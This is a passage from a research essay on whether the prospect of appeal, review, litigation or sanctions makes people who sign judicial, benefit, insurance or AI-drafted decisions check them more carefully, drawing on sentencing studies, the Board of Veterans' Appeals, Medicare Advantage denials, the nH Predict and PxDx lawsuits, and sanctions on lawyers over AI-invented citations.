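*Booker* and the decisions that followed it loosened review much further. By the end of 2007, appeals courts had to defer to the trial judge even on sentences outside the guidelines range. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, measured the effect using records of more than 600,000 defendants from 2000 to 2009, in courthouses that assign cases to judges at random. Before *Booker*, a defendant who drew a judge one standard deviation harsher than average (harsher than about five in six colleagues) got a sentence 2.6 months longer. After the 2007 decisions, the difference was 5.3 months.

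That doubling is consistent with the idea that review had restrained judges, but the Guidelines stopped being binding at the same time as appeals courts began to defer. A judge who had no fear of reversal and followed the Guidelines only because the law required it would also have changed her sentences. Fischman and Schanzenbach's comparison is more informative because the standard of review changed in both directions while the Guidelines were still binding. Yang also traces part of the disparity to prosecutors, who decide when to apply mandatory minimum sentences.

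A wider spread in sentences does not mean less careful judging, because judges who are free to consider an offender's circumstances may study them more closely and then disagree more about what the offender deserves. Some scholars hold that *Booker* improved the quality of sentencing. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75 percent of federal trial judges said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and only 3 percent preferred the mandatory one.

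Racial gaps would be harder to defend in this way. The US Sentencing Commission reported that demographic differences in sentences were smaller while the Guidelines were binding, particularly in the period of *de novo* review after 2003. But a 2011 reanalysis by Ulmer and colleagues, which Yang also cites, found no significant change in racial disparities in sentence length, and Fischman and Schanzenbach later argued that mandatory minimums explained most of the recent increase. If strict review did reduce racial disparities, that would be a strong argument for using it to restrain judges' discretion, but not evidence that it gets them to work harder.

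### Effort when an appeal is unlikely

Berlemann and Christmann came closer to observing care, because they looked at how much effort judges in a German trial court put into each case. They first used the court's case files to estimate how likely an appeal was, based on features that a judge could easily observe, such as the field of law, whether the defendant had a lawyer and how many pages of correspondence the case had produced. These features predicted appeals.

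Berlemann and Christmann then compared the judges' effort in cases with a high and a low predicted chance of appeal. The prediction matters because a sloppy judgment may provoke an appeal, so counting actual appeals could make it look as if the risk of appeal had caused the poor work. They also controlled for complexity, since a complicated case takes more work and gives the loser more to complain about. With complexity held constant, judges still tended to put less effort into cases that were unlikely to go to appeal.

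This study gives the most direct support of any court study for the claim that the threat of challenge makes people more diligent. Its finding matches the overseer's calculation, in which effort falls when there is a lower chance, *d*, that a missed error comes back to her. Berlemann and Christmann see the pattern as a defect because they think effort should follow the difficulty of the case. They think appeals can ensure this only if judges cannot tell in advance which cases will be appealed.

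One reason for caution is that a court file can show traces of a judge's work, such as the length of her written reasons or the number of hearings she held, but not how hard she thought. A judge who expects an appeal may write longer reasons to protect a decision that she reached no more carefully than usual. A case's complexity is also difficult to measure fully. A defendant with a lawyer presents more arguments to answer, so the judge may do more work in that case even if she isn't thinking about an appeal. Finally, the files came from one court, in the year for which its records were most complete.

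Another problem is that the study compares cases with one another, rather than courts with and without appeals. Suppose a judge has ten hours for two cases and gives seven to the one she expects to be appealed. If nobody could appeal, she might give each case five hours. The right of appeal would then have moved her effort from one litigant to another without increasing the total. If people who check AI drafts behaved similarly, they would favour claimants who look likely to sue, as Hübert's model suggests, even if their total checking time stayed the same.

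### How often appeals succeed

A judge's reason to worry about reversal depends partly on how often appeals succeed. *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* (Howell 2026) cites studies from 2004 and 2019 which found that appellants in the United States get any part of a decision reversed, vacated or sent back in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Federal appeals courts finish about 50,000 appeals a year, so at that rate fewer than 5,000 would succeed even in part. State appeals courts handle several hundred thousand more cases.

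Cohen and Dehejia (2024), in *Judges Judging Judges*, report a much higher baseline reversal rate of 39 percent in the federal cases they studied. The difference probably comes mostly from which cases each source counts. Howell points out that courts are more likely to write and publish an opinion when they reverse, so published opinions make reversal look more common than it is.

Even an accurate reversal rate would not measure *d*, because it leaves out errors that nobody appealed and includes appeals that deserved to fail. A rate below 10 percent could mean that trial judges seldom err, that appeals courts defer to them, or that appeals judges are too busy to look closely.

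Howell tested whether overworked appeals judges affirm by habit, in which case giving a court more judges should lead to more reversals. In data on more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts, each additional judgeship was associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the reversal rate, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.3. Howell attributes the uncertainty to the data, since only four courts grew by enough to matter and the software that classified outcomes disagreed with manual checks about 14 percent of the time. An earlier study by Huang found signs that civil reversals became rarer in two federal appeals courts after a surge of immigration cases. The question will matter more if AI tools let agencies issue many more decisions while the number of reviewing judges stays the same, because the threat of reversal, already small, would shrink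 further.

Reversals are also an unreliable sign of error. Cohen and Dehejia found that since 2000, replacing an all-Republican panel with an all-Democratic one raises the reversal rate of Republican-nominated trial judges by about nine percentage points. The effect is about a third smaller for Democratic-nominated trial judges and strongest in ideological cases. *Appellate Court Supervision in the Federal Judiciary*, a study of published civil rights decisions from 1971 to 1999, likewise found that outcomes varied with how closely the appeals panel's preferences matched the trial court's position. Panels were also more likely to affirm a ruling that went against the trial judge's own leanings, perhaps because they found it more believable. Maya Sen, a political scientist at Harvard, found that appeals courts overturn Black trial judges up to 10 percentage points more often than white ones.

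A judge who blames her reversals on the panel she drew has less reason to work harder to avoid another, though she may have a reason to write her rulings with the panel she fears in mind. Blaming the panel therefore weakens the threat of reversal, as an inaccurate appeals court does in Feess and Sarel's model.

### Reversals and promotion

US federal judges hold their posts for life, so promotion is the main career reward that a reversal might put at risk. *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion* (Davidson, Lera and Mahari, 2026) followed 2,588 federal trial judges from 1930 onwards and estimated what affected their chance of promotion to an appeals court in any given year. Only 232 were promoted, a rate of 0.64 percent per judge per year. The table shows the main estimates as changes in the odds of promotion.

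| Difference between otherwise similar judges | Odds of promotion in a given year |
|---|---|
| Appointed by a president of the same party as the current one | About 8 times as high |
| Once clerked for a federal appeals judge or Supreme Court justice | 76% higher |
| Publishes more opinions per year (one standard deviation) | 43% higher |
| Attended one of five elite law schools | 38% higher |
| Higher reversal rate (one standard deviation) | 15% lower |

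For a judge with average prospects, the last row means that her chance of promotion over ten years falls from about 6.2 to 5.3 percent, which is a weak incentive to check every file carefully. The effect in the third row is larger, and it works against careful checking when a judge is short of time. If these correlations reflect what presidents reward, an ambitious judge would gain more by publishing additional opinions than by making her existing ones safer from reversal, and AI drafting makes additional opinions easy to produce.

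Davidson and colleagues think that a judge has almost no chance of promotion while the other party holds the presidency, whatever her record. Judges in their data spent 46 percent of their years of service in this position. During those years, a judge's reversal rate could have mattered to her career only if the presidency later changed hands.

Earlier research found no significant link between reversals and promotion. Davidson and colleagues also found none when they limited their data to the period that research had covered, 2001 to 2012, and they attribute the link they found in the full record to its larger number of promotions. Like Bhuller and Sigstad, they used chance assignment to try to separate bad luck from bad judgment, testing whether judges who happened to draw harsh appeals panels were promoted less. The estimate went slightly the other way, but it was based on 116 promotions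 and was far too imprecise to support a conclusion. It remains possible that presidents never look at reversal rates and that frequently reversed judges miss promotion for other reasons.

When career incentives do change judges' behaviour, they can again lead to conformity. Davidson and colleagues cite a study which found that, while a Supreme Court seat was vacant, appeals judges with a realistic chance of filling it ruled more often for the federal government and more in line with the president's preferences. Judges without such a chance did not change how they ruled.

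Judges may still avoid reversal because they dislike it for its own sake, or because they want to get the law right. Scott's *Understanding Judicial Hierarchy* describes the wish to get the law right as competing with judges' wish to pursue their own policies. The economic models predict that disliking reversal and wanting to get the law right have opposite effects on effort, but court records seldom show which motive a judge has.

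### From deciding a case to checking a draft

Sentencing judges disagree about how severe punishment should be, and they learn from a reversal what the appeals court thinks. The referee who signs a draft that leaves out Dana Reyes's phone record has no such opinion to revise. If a court reverses her, she learns that one draft was wrong. Whether she then reads the next file depends on what she thinks caused the mistake. She may blame the software, and if the agency has updated it since, she may assume the problem is fixed.

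She may also respond as the Norwegian judges did, by changing her results. After a reversal or two, she could start approving more claims. Approvals are seldom appealed, so nobody would correct her if she overreacted.

The overseer in the earlier worked example, who uses a tool that errs in 1 percent of drafts, would get little feedback in any case, because she would face a successful challenge only about once in every 526 drafts. By the time it arrived, she would probably not remember the draft. A judge who heard the witnesses and wrote the judgment herself is more likely to recall what she did and see where it went wrong.

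Fear of reversal might make an overseer follow the AI more closely. Bibas and colleagues expected cautious judges to treat the Guidelines range as a safe harbour if appeals courts deferred more to sentences inside it. An AI draft could become a safe harbour too if managers or courts question overseers more often for departing from it than for signing it.

The draft will usually look like competent legal work. *Judge AI* (Posner, 2026) compared off-the-shelf language models, of the kind judges and arbitrators already use, with human judges and law students in a judicial experiment. The models produced decisions and short opinions that any lawyer would find coherent. They also tended to apply the law as written, whereas the human judges would set it aside when it led to a result they thought wrong. In the sentencing studies, strict review worked by restraining judges who preferred their own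 views to the rules. A draft that already follows the rules needs little restraint of that kind. It may instead need an overseer who notices a missing fact, or one who is willing to say that the usual rule does not fit the case. Strict review discourages overseers from saying that the rule does not fit.

Software can influence overseers who believe they are deciding for themselves. In *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023), participants chose harsher punishments when a search system showed them past cases with harsh punishments, though cases with light punishments had no significant effect. A judge who used such a system and feared an appeal might work hard to justify her decision without ever doubting the conclusion the search results had suggested.

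Berlemann and Christmann's finding seems the most likely to carry over to overseers of AI, because it concerns how people divide limited time, and overseers are short of time too. The drop in effort could be larger for overseers, because one who expects no challenge can sign the draft without opening the file. A German judge who expects no appeal still has to hear the parties and write a judgment, which forces her to learn something about the case.

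## Review and appeal in high-volume benefit and insurance decisions

A referee who signs AI drafts is more like someone who processes benefit or insurance claims in bulk than like a trial judge. Many claims processors already sign decisions that a colleague or a computer has prepared. Agencies and insurers also decide enough claims for researchers to measure how often a review changes the decision.

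### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans who dispute decisions about their benefits, usually disability benefits. Staff attorneys draft the Board's decisions and its judges sign them. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019), some 90 judges historically decided about 50,000 cases a year, or more than two per judge every working day. A veteran who loses can appeal to a specialised federal court, which rarely reverses the Board outright but often sends cases back for a new decision (a remand).

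In 1998 the Board set up a programme to catch legal errors in its decisions before they went out. A team of full-time attorneys reviewed 5 to 10 percent of drafts, chosen at random. When the team found an error, it wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and to have fewer decisions overturned or sent back.

*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this random selection to compare reviewed drafts with the rest across nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. It found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The estimates were precise enough that the study would probably have detected even a modest benefit.

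### An accuracy rate that discouraged finding errors

Ho and colleagues blame the way the Board measured accuracy. One of them, David Ames, had run the review office. For over a decade the Board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate, based on how many sampled drafts its own reviewers had passed. Each error the reviewers recorded lowered that figure, and such measures affected the Board's funding. The reviewers were very lenient about what they counted as an error. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed, the court sent the cases back nearly three-quarters of the time.

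Suppose 300 of 1,000 sampled draft decisions have a defect the court would object to. If strict reviewers flag all 300, the judges have a chance to fix them, but the reported accuracy rate is 70 percent. If lenient reviewers flag only 60, the reported rate is 94 percent, and at least 240 defective decisions go out.

Lenient counting alone would more easily explain a small benefit than no benefit. If the judges had corrected all 60 flagged drafts, the share of defective decisions would have fallen from 30 to 24 percent, which a study of this size could probably detect. So either the judges left many flagged errors uncorrected, or the reviewers flagged errors that had little to do with why the court sent cases back.

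*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), a later review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, gives some support to both explanations. The Board's reviewers looked only for errors they considered "undebatable", and both the team's chief and a majority of the team had to agree on each one. A judge who received a memo could correct the draft, ask the team to reconsider or do nothing, and the Board did not track which. The court was sending back, in full or in part, more than 80 percent of the decisions that veterans appealed. About three-quarters of the reasons the Board recorded for this were failures to explain its findings adequately, and whether an explanation is adequate is usually open to debate.

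The calculation of the accuracy rate was also hard to trust, since one official did it and nobody checked the work. The auditors could not verify the rates for two of the four years they examined because the Board had lost the original error counts. For 2022, the Board reported that 91.9 percent of decisions under its newer appeals process were accurate, just short of its 92 percent goal.

Board officials told the auditors that the law does not define an adequate explanation, which leaves the court free to send back almost anything. They also said that in many cases the two sides agree to a remand in mediation, without a judge examining the case. Curda answers that such an agreement generally involves an admission of error or a need for more information.

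An 80 percent remand rate does not mean that the Board gets 80 percent of cases wrong, because veterans presumably appeal the weakest decisions most often, and a badly explained decision can still be right. But an agency that defines, counts and publishes its own errors has little reason to look hard for them. Nevada's contract for its AI tool has a similar weakness, because the state's own workers judge whether the tool meets the 90 percent bar.

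### Why the experiment says little about deterrence

Comparing reviewed and unreviewed drafts tests whether review corrects errors. It is a poor test of whether the prospect of review makes judges more careful, because every judge faced the same risk of having a draft selected. If that risk had led them all to read their drafts more closely, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would have improved equally, and the difference between them would still have been zero. Nor would the comparison detect improvements from lessons judges learned from old memos and applied to later drafts.

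To measure deterrence, the Board would have had to vary the chance of review. It could have told some judges that the team would read 5 percent of their drafts and others 50 percent, and then compared the drafts that the team did not read.

Judges had little to fear from this review. At the historical caseload, a judge signed about 550 drafts a year. If the team read 5 percent of them and found fault with 6 percent of those, the judge would receive fewer than two memos a year and could ignore them. The team also reviewed drafts before the Board issued the decisions, so a mistake caught in time never became a public reversal. The experiment does not show how judges respond to appeals, which are more embarrassing.

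The court's remands are closer to an after-the-fact challenge, and the Board's judges faced many of them, with returned cases making up almost 14 percent of the Board's workload in 2022. Yet the court kept sending decisions back for the same fault, inadequate explanation. Nobody knows how much worse the explanations would have been without the court. But Board officials told the auditors that reducing remands was not their goal, and Curda lists memos, a monthly digest, training and guidance as responses to errors, but no penalties.

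### How often patients appeal a denial

Few people contest a health insurer's denial. The best figures are for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require advance approval for many expensive services, such as a stay in a nursing facility, and some use AI to review the requests.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent of the total, in 2024, the most recent year with complete figures. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these denials. Insurers hear the first appeal themselves, and they fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the denials they reconsidered. Multiplying these two rates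 gives the share of all denials that insurers overturned, about 9.3 percent, or roughly 380,000 denials.

That is the chance for an average denial, but the chance for a wrongful one depends on how many denials were wrongful, which nobody knows. The table shows the possible range, assuming that every denial the insurers overturned was wrongful.

| Share of denials that were wrongful | Number of wrongful denials | Chance that an appeal corrected a wrongful denial |
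|---|---|---|
| 20% | 820,000 | 46% |
| 50% | 2.05 million | 19% |
| 81% | 3.3 million | 11.5% |
| 100% | 4.1 million | 9% |

The third row assumes that unappealed denials were wrongful as often as appealed ones. That is probably too pessimistic, since patients with a strong case have more reason to appeal. The assumption behind the table, however, is too optimistic. As KFF points out, an insurer may overturn a denial because the doctor later supplied a document missing from the first request. In that case, the original reviewer may have been right on the evidence available. If missing documents explain a quarter of the successful appeals, the chance in the second row falls from 19 to 14 percent.

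If the insurer rejects the appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Independent review can't raise the figures much, because rejected appeals are only 2.2 percent of denials.

The risk of an appeal also varies widely between companies. Patients appealed 19.9 percent of CVS Health's denials but only 1.6 percent of Kaiser's, and Kaiser overturned about half of the denials it reconsidered. A Kaiser reviewer could therefore expect the company to overturn fewer than one denial in 100.

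Newer figures are less complete. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers only the largest insurers in 2025. In Medicare Advantage, these insurers overturned 67 percent of the denials of non-urgent requests that patients appealed. The rules do not require insurers to publish how many appeals they received. Like the Board's accuracy rate, a published overturn rate can improve even when decisions do not, because an insurer can lower it by rejecting appeals that deserve to succeed.

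The 2025 figures also offer weak evidence that outside review influences insurers. The overturn rate was 47 percent in Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43 percent in the federal marketplace for individual insurance, neither of which has automatic independent review of rejected appeals. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers may examine appeals more closely because they know an outsider will see the ones they reject.

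This would be the kind of deterrence that defenders of later challenge hope for, but the evidence is thin. The three markets differ in many other ways, and UnitedHealth overturned 81 percent of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans without any automatic outside review. Insurers might also reverse denials on appeal just to avoid the independent reviewer, without reading the file any more carefully. In either case, the effect would be on the person who hears the appeal, while the person who issued the denial still faces roughly a one-in-nine chance that anyone will appeal it.

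### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Ordinary appeals concern whether a patient should have received the care. Two groups of patients have gone further and sued over whether a human considered their claims at all.

The first case concerns nH Predict, a tool built by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. It predicts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

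His estate and others sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict to deny care in violation of its insurance agreements, and that patients who appealed such denials won about 90 percent of the time but only about 0.2 percent appealed. If both figures were right, appeals would have overturned about one denial in 555.

No court has confirmed either figure. The appeal rate is far below even Kaiser's 1.6 percent, though KFF's data cover all kinds of care and the lawsuit concerns only one. The "90% error rate" that social media posts attribute to the tool comes from the lawsuit. Potter explains that it is based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Even if that share is right, it covers only the few denials that patients appealed, and the rest may have been sounder.

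The remaining claims in the case depend on UnitedHealthcare's promise about who would make the decisions. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains that the company's coverage documents said clinical staff and physicians would make them. The plaintiffs therefore have to show who or what decided, so the lawsuit comes much closer to testing the overseer's diligence than an appeal would. They also need evidence that only the company has. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over more of it, granting at least part of six of the plaintiffs' seven requests, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

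The court has not decided whether nH Predict replaced the clinicians' judgment, or whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of everyone affected. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask permission to do so and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may slip, because in September the same judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and told both sides to propose further extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Even on the May timetable, whoever ended Lokken's coverage in 2022 would wait more than five years to learn whether a jury found fault with that decision.

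### Cigna's bulk sign-offs

The second case began with a ProPublica article, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), which reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor told ProPublica. The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. According to ProPublica's figures, as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, they denied more than 300,000 claims with it over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total.

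An overseer's effort usually can't be observed, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the company's records contained evidence about diligence that a signature would not have shown. Patients learned of it only because journalists obtained internal documents.

Cigna has called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denies that its decisions broke the federal law on employee benefits. PxDx may well be much simpler than a modern AI system, but a doctor who approves its output in batches is in the same position as a person overseeing such a system.

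In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue, without finding that the allegations were true (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs because, by Cigna's account, PxDx had not evaluated their requests. If Cigna is right, half of the plaintiffs were wrong about how the company had denied their requests. Dana Reyes would find it just as hard to tell whether software had drafted her denial.

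By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the judge to let the plaintiffs file their request for a class action on 29 October and to allow written arguments on it until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is pending in Connecticut.

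### Approvals that nobody appeals

Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024, and appeals do not show whether those approvals were correct. The patient gets the treatment and the doctor gets paid, so neither has any reason to appeal. Shavell described this one-sided threat in Social Security cases. If 2 percent of the approvals were mistaken, the appeals system would have corrected none of those 974,000 errors.

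Those who pay for a mistake may object if they can find out about it. Many large American employers pay for their workers' health care themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. Emerson (2026), in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*, reports that six such employers have sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it approved claims improperly and charged undisclosed fees. No court has yet tested these allegations. Few payers have the money and the volume of claims to make such a suit worthwhile.

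An insurer that pays for the care itself has its own reasons to prevent generous decisions, even without appeals. Potter, citing earlier reporting by the news outlet STAT, writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target for staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the number of days predicted by its tool, nH Predict, and that those who missed the target risked discipline. If the reporting is accurate, a reviewer who disagreed with the tool could expect her employer to notice, while one who wrongly agreed with it would hear of the mistake only if the patient appealed.

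### Who pays when an appeal succeeds

An insurer that overturns a wrongful denial pays only for the treatment it already owed, apart from the cost of handling the appeal and any harm to its reputation. Suppose it wrongly denies 1,000 requests for treatment costing $2,000 each, and appeals correct 19 percent of them, as in the second row of the table. It then pays $380,000 of the $2 million it owed and keeps the rest. To remove the profit, each successful appeal would have to cost the insurer about $10,500, including the treatment, which is more than five times the price of the treatment alone.

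An insurer in that position has little financial reason to pass the cost of a reversal on to the reviewer. KFF's data are reported only by company, so they cannot show whether any insurer tracks reversals by reviewer. The named defendants in the UnitedHealth and Cigna suits are companies, so if the plaintiffs win, the doctors who approved the denials would face consequences only if their employer imposed them.

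Insurers have enough reversals that they could hold reviewers to account. At the 2024 rates, a reviewer who issued 1,000 denials in a year would see about 93 of them overturned, whereas the overseer in the earlier worked example faced one successful challenge in 526 drafts. Chance would usually move the reviewer's count by only about nine in either direction, so a reviewer with 130 reversals would stand out clearly among colleagues handling similar requests.

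A reviewer could reduce her reversals by approving more requests, so an employer that counted reversals would also have to check a random sample of approvals, and somebody would have to decide what counts as an error in that sample. The Board of Veterans' Appeals left that decision to its own staff. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that neither courts nor an agency's managers can fix the quality of mass decisions alone. It recommends combining internal review with outside intervention and oversight by the people the decisions affect.

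## Sanctions on lawyers for unchecked AI citations

A lawyer who files a careless brief can lose money, clients and the right to practise, whereas a claims reviewer seldom loses anything when an appeal succeeds. Since 2023, American courts have fined or disciplined lawyers in well over a hundred cases involving citations or quotations invented by AI. These cases are the largest real-world record of people being punished for not checking AI output.

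A hallucinated citation is also unusually clear evidence of carelessness. A lawyer who had tried to read the case would have found that it did not exist, so a court can tell from the brief that nobody checked the citation. The signature on Dana Reyes's denial does not show whether the signer was careless.

### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry into whether existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports what a filing says. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) wrote that a "fake opinion is not 'existing law'". *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how the rule has changed. The 1938 version punished only bad faith, and courts seldom used it. In 1983 the Supreme Court adopted an objective test of reasonableness and made sanctions mandatory, which critics said frightened lawyers away from novel arguments. In 1993 it made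 sanctions optional again and limited them to what is enough to deter the same lawyer, or others in a similar position, from repeating the conduct.

The 1993 version also created a "safe harbour". An opponent who wants a sanction must first warn the lawyer, who can avoid the sanction by withdrawing or correcting the filing within 21 days. The safe harbour does not apply when a court acts on its own initiative, as courts did in nearly all the AI cases Rodriguez lists.

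Courts disagree about how much fault they must find before sanctioning a lawyer under Rule 11 on their own initiative. Most federal appeals courts ask only whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits look for conduct close to contempt of court, and the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a lawyer cited three fake cases that his client had sent him, believing another lawyer had found them. The judge saw at most "extreme carelessness" and held that he could not impose a sanction. Under the bad-faith standard, Rule 11 gives an honest lawyer little reason to check citations unless the opponent is likely to ask for a sanction.

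Rule 11 does not cover discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. At that stage, a court can use its inherent power to discipline the people who appear before it, but only if it finds bad faith or recklessness equivalent to bad faith.

### From a $5,000 fine to suspension

In *Mata*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to defend a client's injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, records that they cited at least six cases that did not exist. When the airline and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He found that they had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and misleading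 the court.

The software developer Simon Willison hoped the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Willison (2025) later called that assumption naive.

Fines stayed low for the next two years. Rodriguez's tables include 31 federal cases up to November 2025 in which a judge imposed or recommended a fine. The median total fine was $2,000 and the highest was $7,500. In May 2025 a federal court in Indiana said that the penalties on other lawyers had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent".

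Two months later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Anna Manasco of Alabama went much further. Three lawyers at Butler Snow were defending the state in a lawsuit over its prisons. According to Artigliere and Hamilton's *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025), one partner added false ChatGPT citations to two routine discovery motions, against the firm's policy. The lawyer who had drafted the motions signed them without checking the partner's citations, and the head of the practice group only skimmed one of the motions. Opposing counsel spotted the fake citations, and all three lawyers admitted fault.

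Manasco reprimanded the lawyers publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to give copies of her decision to their clients and colleagues, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. She wrote that "no lesser sanction will serve the necessary deterrent purpose". Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) quotes her as saying that the firm's repeated warnings about AI showed "the need for more than a fine and reprimand".

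The largest payment by American lawyers came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon. *AI Hallucination Sanctions*, a guide from the legal-data company Vaquill, reports that orders in December 2025 and March 2026 required two lawyers to pay $110,204.38 in total, and that the court dismissed their side's claims. The lawyers had deleted fake cases from their filings but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support, which the court called a cover-up. Only $15,500 of the total was a penalty. The rest reimbursed the other side's legal fees, so the total reflects the work the fakes caused more than how severely the judge wanted to punish the lawyers.

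In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers. *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) describes a firm in which unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. One brief cited two cases that did not exist, and the government's lawyers did not point this out. One of the firm's lawyers noticed while preparing for the hearing, and the firm then asked the court to substitute real cases with similar names, calling the originals typographical errors. At the hearing the lawyer denied three times that anyone had used AI before conceding that it was possible.

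The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and barred both from practising before it for six months, ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports. Their clients had already won the appeal. The court found that the lawyers had broken the rules by signing and filing a brief without reading the cases it cited, and stressed that using AI was not itself a violation.

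Five days later, in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Judge Sharion Aycock of Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a dispute over legal fees because both sides had cited hallucinated cases. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports fines of $3,500 and $2,500 for the two out-of-state lawyers, whom she also barred from her district for two years. She fined the two local lawyers, who had signed the briefs without reviewing them, $1,000 each. Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".

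Later orders in 2026 have not followed a clear scale. A Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers at fault but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The third, a local lawyer like those in *Withers*, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors. In New York, a federal judge ended a case because of false citations and then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the bar (Law360, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

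State bars have begun to act as well. Daily Journal reports that one California lawyer agreed to a recommended suspension with 30 days actually served, and another faces charges that include falsely certifying that he had verified a nonexistent case.

### Penalties for hiding the mistake

Many of these penalties depended heavily on what the lawyers did after someone noticed the fakes. In *LNU* the judges wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had admitted using AI and apologised at the first opportunity. The Fifth Circuit said much the same when it fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026. In 2023 a Colorado lawyer served a 90-day suspension after he discovered fake cases before a hearing, kept quiet and blamed an intern.

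Leniency for lawyers who confess helps to correct errors quickly, but it also weakens the deterrent against carelessness. A lawyer deciding whether to read the cases she cites can expect to own up if anyone catches her, and so to face only the small fine for an honest mistake. The threat of suspension then gives her a reason to tell the truth later rather than to read the cases now.

In *Johnson* and *Withers*, by contrast, the lawyers admitted what had happened and the judges removed them anyway. Those two orders punish failure to check more directly than those in *Mata* or *LNU*. A lawyer who has followed all these cases still could not predict what sanction she would face for an honest but careless mistake.

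### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database to track court decisions about hallucinated material. To qualify, a decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court must have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content. Charlotin makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to count fake citations that no court mentioned. He told a reporter he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found, according to MPR News (2025).

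The database grew from 206 cases in July 2025 to 1,455 in May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill's analysis of the downloadable data. That is about five new cases a day since May. ComplexDiscovery reports that Charlotin has described days on which ten courts flagged fabricated filings.

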